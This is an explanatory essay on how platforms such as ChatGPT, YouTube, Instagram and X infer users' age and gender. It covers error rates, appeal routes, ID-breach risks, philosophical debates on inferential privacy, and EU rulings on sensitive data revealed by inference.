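Since December 2025, Australia has required major social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law bars platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age, which gives them a reason to look for other evidence. Canada's government introduced a similar bill in June 2026, also with an age limit of 16, but it had not become law by mid-September, according to Blake's *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts* (2026).

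Some laws require stronger proof of age than an estimate from behaviour. *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) lists seven methods that comply with the UK's Online Safety Act, including photo ID, face analysis and credit card checks. Email-based estimation, which looks at where else someone has used an email address, is the closest of the seven to behavioural inference. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, ChatGPT users in Italy have to verify their age whatever their behaviour suggests.

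### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI started to roll out age estimates in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about. Neither document explains how much weight each signal gets, or how OpenAI learned the true ages of the users it trained the model on.

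The estimate can override a user's stated date of birth, and it can change. A new prediction may move an account to teen mode after a year in adult mode. If Robin sent more messages about an exam timetable in May, they might look like a schoolchild's, although many 30-year-olds also sit exams.

Since August 2026, anyone who states an age of 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes automatically into a version called ChatGPT for Teens, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. It restricts:

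- graphic violence and gore
- risky viral challenges
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting

The account otherwise keeps working, and OpenAI shows no adverts in it. A wrong guess would therefore be a minor problem for many adults, and some might even prefer the result. It would be a bigger problem for a crime novelist or someone who wants to discuss an eating disorder frankly.

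An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI promises to stop predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it.

That promise seems to let Robin opt out of the estimates altogether, though the option may not be open to everyone. According to OpenAI's help page, availability varies by account, and the settings menu doesn't offer verification to accounts already identified as adult. An adult whom the system has identified correctly so far may therefore be unable to stop it from estimating their age again. The page gives an email address for objections.

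OpenAI did not launch age prediction in the European Union when it launched it elsewhere. In January it promised that the system would arrive there "in the coming weeks", and Notebookcheck found the same promise still on OpenAI's help page in August. The promise was gone by late November, but its removal doesn't show whether the system had started.

### YouTube, Instagram and Discord

Google began testing age estimates on a small set of American users in the summer of 2025, after using them in other countries, and announced a gradual rollout in Canada in September 2026. On YouTube, the signals used to estimate age include what people search for, the categories of video they watch and the age of the account. The system does not use the birthday on the account to select which protections to apply.

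Brooks (2025), in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, explains that Google applies its age estimates beyond YouTube. For anyone it judges under 18, it turns off personalised adverts, disables location history in Maps and blocks adults-only apps. YouTube adds reminders to take a break and blocks age-restricted videos. A misjudged adult therefore loses access to whole videos and apps, a heavier restriction than most ChatGPT users would notice.

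Google offers more ways to appeal than OpenAI does. 9to5Google lists a government ID, a digital ID, a credit card, a phone number lookup and a selfie. In Canada, according to Blake, Google learns whether the person passed the selfie check but doesn't receive the photo or a precise age. For an ID check, Google keeps the date of birth and deletes the image after a short period.

Google calls such a system "age estimation". McConvey (2026), in *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*, questions the label and points out that under an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, "age inference" should rest on verified information. A mortgage, for example, is verified information that implies its holder is an adult, whereas a taste for cartoons is unverified and a weak guide to age.

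Instagram works in a similar way. Ruchica S reports in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* that Meta is extending its age checks worldwide, and that Instagram can put an account into teen mode even if the birthday listed on it is an adult's. Meta says its signals include birthday messages from friends. If a friend writes "happy 17th!" under one of Robin's photos, the friend has disclosed Robin's age, and Instagram doesn't need to infer it from subtler signals. The same message, written as a joke on a 40th birthday, could mislead the software.

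The chat service Discord has drawn some of the strongest protests. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in its campaign page *ONLINE ID CHECKS = SURVEILLANCE AND CENSORSHIP*, accuses Discord of locking critical functions for anyone who won't provide an ID, a face scan or financial information. If that description is right, adults lose more by declining a check on Discord than on ChatGPT.

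### Published error rates and the one detailed test

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published an error rate for its age estimates, and there seems to be no public figure for Instagram or Discord. Google has said its system worked well in earlier markets, but gave no numbers. Nobody outside these companies can say what share of adults they wrongly restrict.

The best-known figure for ChatGPT is the share of minors whom OpenAI's system took for adults, which was about 12% "at times", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. The same report said about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives about 12 million children taken for adults. That may be too high, since children who state their true age go into teen mode whatever the model predicts. The 12% is also an internal figure from before March 2026, and the model may have changed since.

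When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. Their organisation, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, then tested this by opening several accounts with a stated age of 19 and writing as young adolescents. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that none of the accounts moved to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

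This failure is striking because the user's age was in the conversation by the end, so no inference was needed. The separate system that assigns accounts to teen mode still didn't act on it. The result also fits poorly with OpenAI's January statement that when it is unsure of someone's age, or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". A week-old account whose user claims to be 19 but talks about middle school seems to be such a case.

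The test can't establish an error rate, though, because it used only a few accounts, all run by people imitating children. The system may also need more than a week of activity. If so, a real child would be unprotected in the meantime, but the long-run miss rate would be lower than the test suggests.

There is even less evidence about misjudged adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and resented having to give up privacy to get out. Android Authority quoted a YouTube user who babysat relatives' children and worried that letting them watch their shows on the account could affect its age estimate. YouTube answered that its model weighs many signals and doesn't depend on any single genre. About 116,000 people had signed a petition against the system by the time Biometric Update published *Google applies age verification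 algorithm to Google Search*. These complaints show that errors happen and that people object, but not whether the errors affect one adult in 50 or one in 5,000.

Research on other data gives some reason to expect errors near the age of 18. Age estimates from Facebook Likes were typically off by more than six years, and an open language model given donated ChatGPT histories recognised almost none of the users over 45. OpenAI and Google should do better because they have far more data and need only decide whether a user is under 18, but people's habits hardly change when they reach that age.

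### A small error rate among a billion users

OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. On a service of that size, even a very accurate model would misclassify millions of adults. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose a service has 900 million adult users and 100 million under 18. Of the under-18s, 80 million gave their true age at sign-up and are already in teen mode. The model has to find the other 20 million among the 920 million accounts registered with an adult age. The table shows the model's results at three cutoffs.

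| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Share of under-18s found | Adults restricted | Under-18s found | Under-18s missed | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 4.5 million | 10 million | 10 million | 31% |
| 2% | 70% | 18 million | 14 million | 6 million | 56% |
| 10% | 90% | 90 million | 18 million | 2 million | 83% |

The model is strong, with an AUC of about 0.97 if the scores of adults and under-18s follow bell curves of equal width. Yet at the middle cutoff it restricts 18 million adults, and more than half of the people it flags are adults. This happens because under-18s hold only about 2% of the accounts that remain after excluding teenagers who gave their real age.

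Moving from the middle row to the bottom one protects 4 million more children and restricts 72 million more adults, or 18 adults for each extra child. Whether that is worth it depends on what teen mode takes away. It may be reasonable to briefly stop 18 adults from writing violent role play to keep one 13-year-old out of it. It seems less reasonable if each of those adults then has to upload a passport. A service that chooses the safer experience whenever a user's age is uncertain moves towards the bottom row.

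The youngest adults would also be misclassified more often than older ones. If 70 million of the adults were aged 18 to 20 and that group accounted for half of the 18 million mistakes, about 13% of them would be in teen mode, compared with about 1% of older adults. A company could truthfully report an overall error rate of 2% without revealing this difference.

Repeating the predictions increases the number of adults wrongly flagged. If each adult had a 0.2% chance of being wrongly flagged in any month, 2.4% (1 − 0.998¹²), or about 21 million people, would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. The real number would probably be lower, because the same adults with youthful habits would tend to be flagged repeatedly.

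### Fewer identity checks, more profiling

The main argument for estimating age is that demanding ID, the obvious alternative, is worse for privacy. If the invented service required an ID from everyone who gave an adult birthday, 920 million people would have to show one. With the middle cutoff, only the 18 million adults misjudged as minors would have a reason to. Estimates can also identify children whom the service would miss if it only asked for their birthday, and people who want to protect those children are responding to real deaths.

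Supporters add that confirming someone's age needn't reveal who they are. Biometric Update's *Canada joins push for social media age assurance* makes this point against critics such as Michael Geist, a Canadian privacy lawyer who warns that a social media age limit would create privacy risks for millions of people. The distinction is sound in principle, but it is less reassuring when the estimate comes from a logged-in account that already holds a person's name, searches and viewing history.

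Google stresses that its method involves no additional data collection. The method does use data Google already has, but it produces new information about the user's age. Google now treats a search for a homework answer, for example, as evidence of age. To find 20 million children, the service in the example also has to profile 900 million adults, and it has to do so repeatedly because the predictions change. Critics object to this even when every estimate is correct.

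The complaint about appeals is narrower but more pressing for people like Robin. Biometric Update notes that ChatGPT's system falls back on selfie biometrics when a user disputes the result, so a method meant to avoid face scans and ID checks can still lead to one for people it misjudges. Adults can decline and stay in teen mode indefinitely. But someone who has withheld personal details from every service may have to either submit a picture of their face or go without the full product.

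People who reveal little could face that choice more often. A new account with a short history gives a model less evidence of adulthood, and OpenAI says it applies the protections when information is incomplete. If the company follows that policy, Robin's reticence could make a restriction more likely. We can't tell how large the effect is without error rates broken down by how much data each user has.

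Child-safety groups, by contrast, object that the estimates do too little. Fowler, who works with the Common Sense Media institute that ran the test, wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving access. Stronger checks would catch more false birthdays but remove the main privacy advantage of estimation. Johnson and Zhang (2026), writing for a technology think tank in *Comments to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, argue that age checks have a place in protecting children but shouldn't become a default condition of using the internet.

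Publishing separate error rates for adults and children, each split by age, would help settle part of this dispute. The companies could estimate both rates from volunteers who verify their age for a test. Data from appeals alone wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out misclassified adults who stay in teen mode without appealing.

### Breaches of identity documents and selfies

People have some reason to fear handing over documents. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used them to review appeals about age, so the people affected had tried to correct a decision. Three months earlier, hackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men. Users had submitted those images to verify their accounts, and Tea had promised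 in its privacy policy to delete them after the check.

The two cases show that a breach can happen through a contractor or an old store of files that the user has never heard of. Neither case involved Persona or Google's age checks, and neither shows how likely a breach is for any one user.

Deleting uploaded IDs quickly limits how many a breach can expose. Suppose a third of the 18 million misjudged adults in the earlier example upload an ID over a year. A company that kept every ID would hold 6 million by the end of the year. One that deleted each ID after seven days would hold about 115,000 at a time, if the uploads arrived evenly. That is still more than the Discord breach exposed, and an intruder who went unnoticed for months could copy IDs as they came in.

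In its draft guidance, *Designing age assurance to be privacy-protective*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada tells providers to collect as little data as possible and avoid keeping it. A selfie that never leaves the phone comes closest to that standard, because it creates no central store of data to steal. But a face scan also only estimates age, so a young-looking 19-year-old may fail it and have to show ID.

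## Twitter's gender guesses and the ethical dispute over profiling

An adult whom OpenAI's system wrongly puts in teen mode will probably notice because the product changes, but a wrong gender guess on Twitter (now X) is easier to miss because it appears only in the user's account settings. Twitter has for years assigned a gender to users who never stated one, and in 2014 it said its guesses were more than 90% accurate. Boing Boing (2014) doubted that figure, partly because some accounts belong to organisations, jokers or bots, for which no gender would be correct.

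### What users found in their settings

Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, surveyed 109 Twitter users over four days in May 2020. The short survey explained how to find the gender Twitter had assigned them and asked whether it was correct. It was wrong for 21 of them, or 19%.

| Respondents | Number | Wrong gender | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
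| Straight men | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Straight women | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Bisexual men and women | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Non-binary people | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 10 | 2 | 20% |

(Non-binary people are those who don't identify simply as a man or a woman. The paper gives their error rate as 100%, but its own counts show three errors among four people.)

The team expected Twitter to mislabel gay men more often than straight men, because of the old stereotype of gay men as feminine, and concluded that the survey confirmed this. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because even if Twitter were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least as large as six errors to two would turn up by chance in about one survey in seven. The team also recruited people through Twitter itself, starting from the lead researcher's account, and users with a wrong label may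 have been more willing to answer.

The 19% error rate includes 16 respondents who said they had told Twitter their gender, so it doesn't measure only Twitter's guesses. Of those 16, 15 had the right label. Among the other 93, the error rate was 22%. Most of those 93 couldn't remember whether they had ever stated a gender, so some of the correct labels may have come from answers they had given and forgotten.

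### The larger survey and X's policy in 2026

A later survey by some of the same researchers, *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), is more informative. In November 2023, the team recruited X users from several continents through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. About 720 of them said they hadn't given a gender when they registered. X had assigned the wrong gender to 72 of these users, or 10%.

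X's error rate varied widely between groups. It was 13% for women and 7% for men, and about 18% for people who weren't straight and 5% for those who were. The widest gap was between users whom the paper counts as cisgender (broadly, those whose gender matches their sex at birth), at 6%, and all other users, at 40%. The paper reports 52 errors among cisgender users in one place, but only 38 fits its other totals. Non-cisgender users were 12% of those studied and received nearly half of the wrong labels.

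These results also suggest another explanation for the earlier figures for gay men. When the team included sex, sexual orientation and gender expression in one model, orientation no longer made a significant difference, but gender expression still made a large one. X may have mislabelled some users because of how they present themselves, whatever their orientation.

X still infers gender. Its page on data processing, as it stood in October 2026, lists age and gender, but not race, among the inferences X uses to rank timelines, suggest accounts and choose adverts. X bases these inferences on data that include a user's location, the links they click and the accounts they exchange direct messages with. It may share the results with advertisers, other business partners and law enforcement. The page gives no error rates.

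Users can change the guess once they find it. When the researchers tried this on the desktop site, it took several menus and a password, and they found no way to do it in the phone app. According to Inverse, users in 2020 could choose male or female or type their own option. Unless Robin typed something evasive, correcting a wrong guess would mean disclosing the trait Robin had chosen not to state.

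The 2023 survey also included the question "Should Twitter assume your gender?" About a quarter of respondents were neutral, and roughly three-quarters of the rest said no. The word "assume" may have encouraged that answer, and people with a wrong label were more negative than others. But only about 5% of all respondents reported a wrong guess, so most of those who objected can't have been mislabelled. Better accuracy wouldn't satisfy them, and philosophers disagree about whether their complaint is legitimate.

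### The Inference Principle

One tradition holds that people give up their right to privacy over what they make public. In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that someone who leaves a picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived the right to keep it private, even if they left it there by accident. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same reasoning seems to cover anything a visitor can work out from the picture.

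Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends this conclusion as the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones, who owns a pickup truck, tells a neighbour, Tim, all about it. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of that truck usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones didn't want Tim to know this, but Mainz finds it hard to see which step could have been wrong, since Jones chose to talk about the truck, the data were public, and the calculation itself is unobjectionable. Mainz adds that merely knowing something about a person doesn't violate their rights, although acting on the knowledge may.

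The principle protects less of the profiling trade than it seems to, because it applies only if the company obtained all the underlying data legitimately. Mobilewalla could hardly appeal to it if the FTC's allegations about auction data are true. Mainz also concedes that a social network may do wrong when it takes people's details from their friends' contact lists. The principle fits Robin's public tags better, since Robin chose to post them.

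Much of the dispute depends on whether inferring a fact about someone is more like thinking about what they have shown you or like looking through their wall. Mainz cites another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, who sees no relevant difference between learning a fact with an X-ray device and inferring it from statistics. Mainz answers that the statistician, unlike the person with the X-ray device, may have started from legitimate information. This answer has some force, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether someone who shares a fact also gives up any claim over what follows from it.

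### Traits people did not mean to reveal

Rumbold and Wilson reject that assumption. They begin with Samaritans Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland. Twitter users could sign up to be alerted when someone they followed posted a tweet that suggested distress. The app didn't inform the people whose tweets it scanned. Samaritans said the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after its launch.

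Rumbold and Wilson argue that a person can only waive a right intentionally. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car still owns the car. Likewise, a person who deliberately posts one fact waives privacy over that fact, but not over anything else they didn't realise it would reveal. In their example, an actress called Annabel publishes her DNA to promote medical research. A geneticist finds in it a rare disorder that she had kept secret, and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that this violates her right to privacy, even though she had made all the DNA public.

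They accept an awkward consequence of this view. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce her illness from her anecdotes, he would infringe her privacy just by working it out. But they add that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, and that a good enough reason, such as a detective's need to investigate a suspect, can justify an infringement. The duty covers only what an observer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private.

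Mainz replies that consent may depend on what people communicate, in which case they can waive a right by mistake. The view also seems to demand too much of ordinary people. If Tim already knew how truck owners vote and couldn't resist drawing the conclusion, he would have to avoid looking at Jones's driveway. This is a good objection to a rule for neighbours, but it is weaker against a rule for companies such as X, which can choose whether to build a model that guesses gender, run it and store the results.

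A harder problem for Rumbold and Wilson is how X could know who minds. Robin may have left the gender field blank to keep a secret or just to save time. They suggest that a reasonable observer should allow for the chance that someone belongs to a minority with different norms. On a network as large as X, some users are bound to be transgender people who haven't told their families. X can't exempt them without guessing who they are, so it would have to ask everyone or stop guessing gender.

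The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's idea of "predictive privacy" is that a company can violate people's privacy by predicting sensitive facts about them, without their knowledge or against their will, from data about many others. This idea addresses more directly how a few people's disclosures can expose everyone who resembles them, which Rumbold and Wilson's focus on each person's own intentions tends to leave out.

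### Settings and harms

Helen Nissenbaum, who described the "tyranny of the minority" with Barocas, also proposed a theory called contextual integrity. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, personal information should flow according to the norms of its setting, even when that setting is public. Those norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the information passes between them.

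When Robin messages friends about an exam timetable, the friends learn about an exam. If a platform turns the message into an age estimate and sells it to advertisers, the type of information, the recipient and the terms all change. The theory fits Monteiro and colleagues' finding that people's comfort with an inference depended on who would use it.

Its weakness is that the norms of a new setting may be missing or disputed. X could argue that after more than a decade of gender guesses, the practice is normal for social networks. But few users can have accepted that norm if they don't know about the guesses, and many respondents in 2023 were surprised to learn of them.

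The legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks the law should focus on use, harm and risk instead of the type of data, partly because of what can be inferred. If a gym tag can reveal gender and a radio station can reveal ethnicity, nearly all data are sensitive, and a list of sensitive types protects very little. Mainz's position is close to this in practice. Mainz accepts that Facebook may act wrongly if it uses an inferred political view to manipulate a voter, but thinks the wrong lies in the manipulation, not the inference.

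Under a harm-based approach, the harm is hard to prove. Robin would struggle to show that a job advert didn't appear because of a gender label. Each user's loss may also be too small to complain about, even if the total across users is large.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the differences between these positions easier to see. Robin is a woman, and X correctly labels her as one but never uses the label. Dana is a transgender woman who hasn't told her family. X correctly labels her a woman, and adverts for women's clothes on a shared computer reveal her gender to her family. Mia tries to join an app for women that checks newcomers by guessing their gender from their posts. The app wrongly labels her a man and rejects her.

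| Position | Robin: correct and unused | Dana: correct, and outs her | Mia: wrong, and denies a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Principle | No violation if X obtained the data legitimately | The guess is acceptable, but showing the adverts may be wrong | No answer, because the principle concerns correct inferences |
| No waiver without intent | An infringement if X had reason to think she wanted privacy | The guess and the adverts can both infringe her right | Unclear, because the argument concerns true facts |
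| Contextual integrity | Depends on whether turning posts into labels fits the setting | A breach, because the information reaches her family | A breach if posts aren't an accepted basis for admission |
| Harm and risk | No harm yet, but the stored label could leak | A serious harm | A clear harm, whether or not it concerns privacy |

Defenders of all four positions can condemn what happened to Dana, but they disagree about when the wrong began. Mainz would allow the guess and look for a wrong in the adverts. For Rumbold and Wilson, the guess itself may have been an infringement. The difference matters because X could not tell that these adverts, which it also showed to other women, were dangerous. If a company can't tell which of its guesses will hurt someone, a duty that begins only when it uses them may come too late to prevent the harm.

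Mia's complaint is mainly about unfair treatment. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy, and that seems right. Cases like hers help explain why some legal scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences. Her appeal does raise a privacy problem, because she would probably have to prove her gender, much as adults in ChatGPT's teen mode have to prove their age.

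The positions differ most on Robin's case, which is also the hardest to call a serious wrong. Nobody has used Robin's label yet, but someone could later, since X's policy allows it to share inferences with advertisers and law enforcement. Robin therefore has some reason to object before that happens.

### Whether a classifier can detect gender

In these cases, a guess about gender counts as either right or wrong, which critics of gender classifiers think misdescribes what the software does. Quaresmini and Zanotti write in *Fairness Through Feedback* (2025) that people usually think these systems detect gender, but that many sort people by observable features that correlate, at best, with sex.

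Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* examines software that assigns gender from photos and videos. In their 2021 paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues draw two objections from Keyes's work, that treating gender as a property of the body harms transgender people and that a system with two categories can't classify non-binary people correctly. On this view, gender is mainly internal, something a person can state but an observer can't measure. They also cite research by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham suggesting that many people consider misgendering by a machine more harmful than misgendering by a person.

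The objection also applies to guesses from posts and Likes. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) examines Twitter users whose language isn't easily associated with their gender. A model trained on average differences between men and women will tend to mislabel such users. One respondent to the 2023 survey, whom X had labelled male, posted mainly about research and politics and wondered whether X was implying these were male activities.

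Adding a third category would not solve the problem, because the software would then have to guess who is non-binary, which is probably more intrusive than the original guess. Racial categories cause similar problems. DeepCity's labels, for example, had no Hispanic category.

The best reply is that people often discriminate based on the identity they perceive, as when a landlord turns away a tenant on sight. A record of how others see someone therefore measures something that can affect how that person is treated, which is part of the case for using race estimates in audits.

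This reply works as long as researchers don't present perceived gender as gender itself. Interviewers for the European Social Survey record what gender they think each participant is. Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy group, objects that observation can't establish a person's gender or sex. This is a fair objection to calling the interviewers' records "gender", but the records may still be good evidence of how strangers see the participants.

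A guess from behaviour is a less natural measure of how others perceive someone's gender, because nobody has looked at the person. If X labelled Robin a man because of posts about football boots, people who met Robin might still see a woman. But the label would affect how X treated Robin. If an employer aimed a job advert at men, X would show it to the users it had labelled male, which would include some women and exclude some men. Anyone auditing that advert would need X's labels as well as users' own answers about their gender.

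Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommend that Twitter ask users their gender and, if they decline to give it, not infer it without their consent. That seems right for adverts and timelines. The team says advertising tolerates many classification errors, so leaving some users unlabelled should cost the company fairly little. A service that needs to protect children or detect biased adverts has a stronger reason to estimate a trait. Rumbold and Wilson allow such reasons to outweigh a person's privacy, but a slightly better choice of adverts seems unlikely to justify the same exception.

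## Inferred traits under European and Californian law

EU law comes close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that someone who posts one fact keeps a claim over what others can infer from it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies and public bodies to process "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Until 2022 it was unclear how far the ban applied to traits that nobody had stated and that could only be inferred.

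### A partner's name in a Lithuanian register

The case that largely settled this began with a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. Lithuania published these declarations online, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A man known in the case as OT failed to file one, and Lithuania's ethics commission sanctioned him. He challenged the decision, and a Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, how to interpret the GDPR.

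A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can infer sexual orientation from it. If a man called Tomas named his partner as Jonas in a declaration, readers would infer from the first name that Jonas was a man and conclude that Tomas was gay.

Article 9 could have been read more narrowly, because it refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or religion but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might require a more direct link. According to Wiggin, a law firm, the court rejected this reading because it would treat some sensitive traits differently from others and not fit the GDPR as a whole. The court also relied on the law's aim of giving people a high level of protection.

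In *Case C-184/20* (2022), usually called *OT*, the CJEU held that data can reveal a trait indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing. Publishing the partner's name therefore counted as processing special category data. The court also found that the Lithuanian law didn't properly balance fighting corruption with protecting privacy. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* concludes that people could now oppose such publications when readers can infer sensitive facts from them and publication isn't strictly necessary.

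### Facebook's tracking and an online pharmacy

A year later, the court applied the rule to online behaviour. Meta had challenged an order from Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, to stop combining Facebook users' accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent. In *Case C-252/21*, decided in July 2023, the CJEU held that linking visits to certain sites with a user's account can count as processing special category data. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* lists gay dating sites, political party websites and health-related websites as examples. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether Meta's data could actually reveal such traits.

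Under the judgment, the ban also applies when the revealed information is wrong, such as an incorrect guess about someone's religion, and when the company did not set out to learn it.

Both rulings left open how certain a deduction has to be. The court partly answered this in October 2024 in *Lindenapotheke*, a case about a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' names, addresses and orders were health data even though a customer might be buying for someone else, and that a certain degree of probability was enough. This matters for demographic inference, which seldom produces more than a probability.

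### The rule applied to a check-in history

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, notes that location data can reveal someone's presence in a gay bar or at a hospital. It also describes a courier company that tracks employees' work phones, notices one person's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic, and infers an illness. The table applies the rulings to these examples and others. The court has not ruled on check-ins, so the last column is a prediction.

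| Record | Trait it may reveal | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly tags at a mosque | Religion | Special category |
| Lunchtime visits to a clinic | Health | Special category |
| Frequent tags at a gay bar | Sexual orientation | Special category |
| A stored label, "probably Hispanic" | Ethnic origin | Special category, even if wrong |
| A home in a neighbourhood where one ethnic group is 80% of residents | Ethnic origin | Arguable if the company never makes the guess |
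| Tags at a gym and a college library | Gender and age | Ordinary personal data |

A company might reply that straight people also go to gay bars. Grindr, a gay dating app, made a similar argument in Norway, where it claimed that using the app didn't reveal a person's orientation because women and straight people could download it too. The Norwegian courts rejected this after five years of litigation, according to noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). (noyb is an Austrian privacy group that brings many such cases.)

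Weak clues are harder to classify. Suppose 10% of people belong to an ethnic group, and its members are 1.2 times as likely as others to tag a certain taqueria. One tag raises the probability that Robin belongs to the group only from 10% to about 12%, but twenty independent tags of the same strength would raise it to 81%. Judging each tag by itself would leave the whole history unprotected, but treating every tag as sensitive would extend protection to data about almost any place a person could go. No ruling sets the probability at which an inference becomes sensitive.

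Robin also posted the tags publicly, and Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The court reads this exception narrowly. In the Meta case, it held that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public, and that clicking a Like button does so only if the user has deliberately chosen to let anyone see it. Robin chose to publish the visits, but not necessarily an ethnic origin. In another case, also decided in October 2024, Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had mentioned at a public event that he was gay. The court held that this did not permit Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. A tag at a taqueria is less explicit than Schrems's statement, so it should count for less.

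### Age and gender as ordinary personal data

Age and gender are not special categories, so a company may estimate them without meeting the conditions of Article 9. The estimates are still personal data, and the company must:

- have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights don't outweigh
- tell people why it processes their data
- use no more data than it needs, and take reasonable steps to keep them accurate
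- give Robin a copy of the estimate on request, and correct it if it is wrong
- stop profiling Robin for direct marketing if Robin objects

Two rulings from 2025 show that these duties can have some force. In January the CJEU considered a French rail company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket. The court held that addressing people by their presumed gender wasn't indispensable to selling them a train journey. A company that can't justify asking for a customer's gender would also struggle to justify guessing it for the same purpose.

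In March the court held that Hungary had to correct the gender it had recorded for a refugee, a transgender man, without requiring proof of surgery. The case concerned a public register, but the duty of accuracy applies to platforms too. Someone in the EU whom X has mislabelled can therefore use the settings menu or rely on a legal right to correction.

Advertising rules are much stricter for ethnic origin than for age or gender. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data, even if the user consents. A platform may aim an advert at users it has inferred to be women, but not at users it has inferred to be Hispanic. The Act also bans adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

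### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) lists lower compliance costs as its immediate aim. An internal draft that leaked earlier that month would have largely reversed *OT*.

Under the leaked draft, which noyb printed beside the existing law, Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a trait of a specific person. An explanatory passage excluded traits that someone could learn only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. This closely follows the court's wording in *OT* but reaches the opposite result. The passage also excluded information that did not concern a particular person "with certainty", which could have removed Article 9 protection even from a stored label such as "probably Hispanic".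 The draft's justification was that such data mostly pose no significant risk, so the GDPR's general rules are enough.

noyb's best objection concerns people like Robin. Someone who announced an illness would have kept the extra protection, while someone who hid it would have lost the protection once a company deduced it. The group describes a woman who lost a pregnancy and had never mentioned it online. Advertising systems deduced that she was pregnant and went on showing her adverts for children's products, suited to the age the child would have been. In another of its examples, Austria's postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for political mailings. It was fined €16 million.

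noyb adds that it has hardly ever seen a case in which data revealed a sensitive trait directly, so Article 9 would have lost most of its use. That probably goes too far. People bring disputes to noyb when the status of the data is contested, and nobody disputes that a hospital record reveals something about health. But for profiling based on behaviour, which is nearly always indirect, the change would have been drastic.

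The Commission dropped the change to the definition of sensitive data from the proposal it published on 19 November, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The proposal instead adds two exceptions to Article 9. One lets people confirm their identity with biometric data that stay under their sole control. The other covers "residual" sensitive data in AI systems, if the developer tries to avoid collecting such data and removes what it finds.

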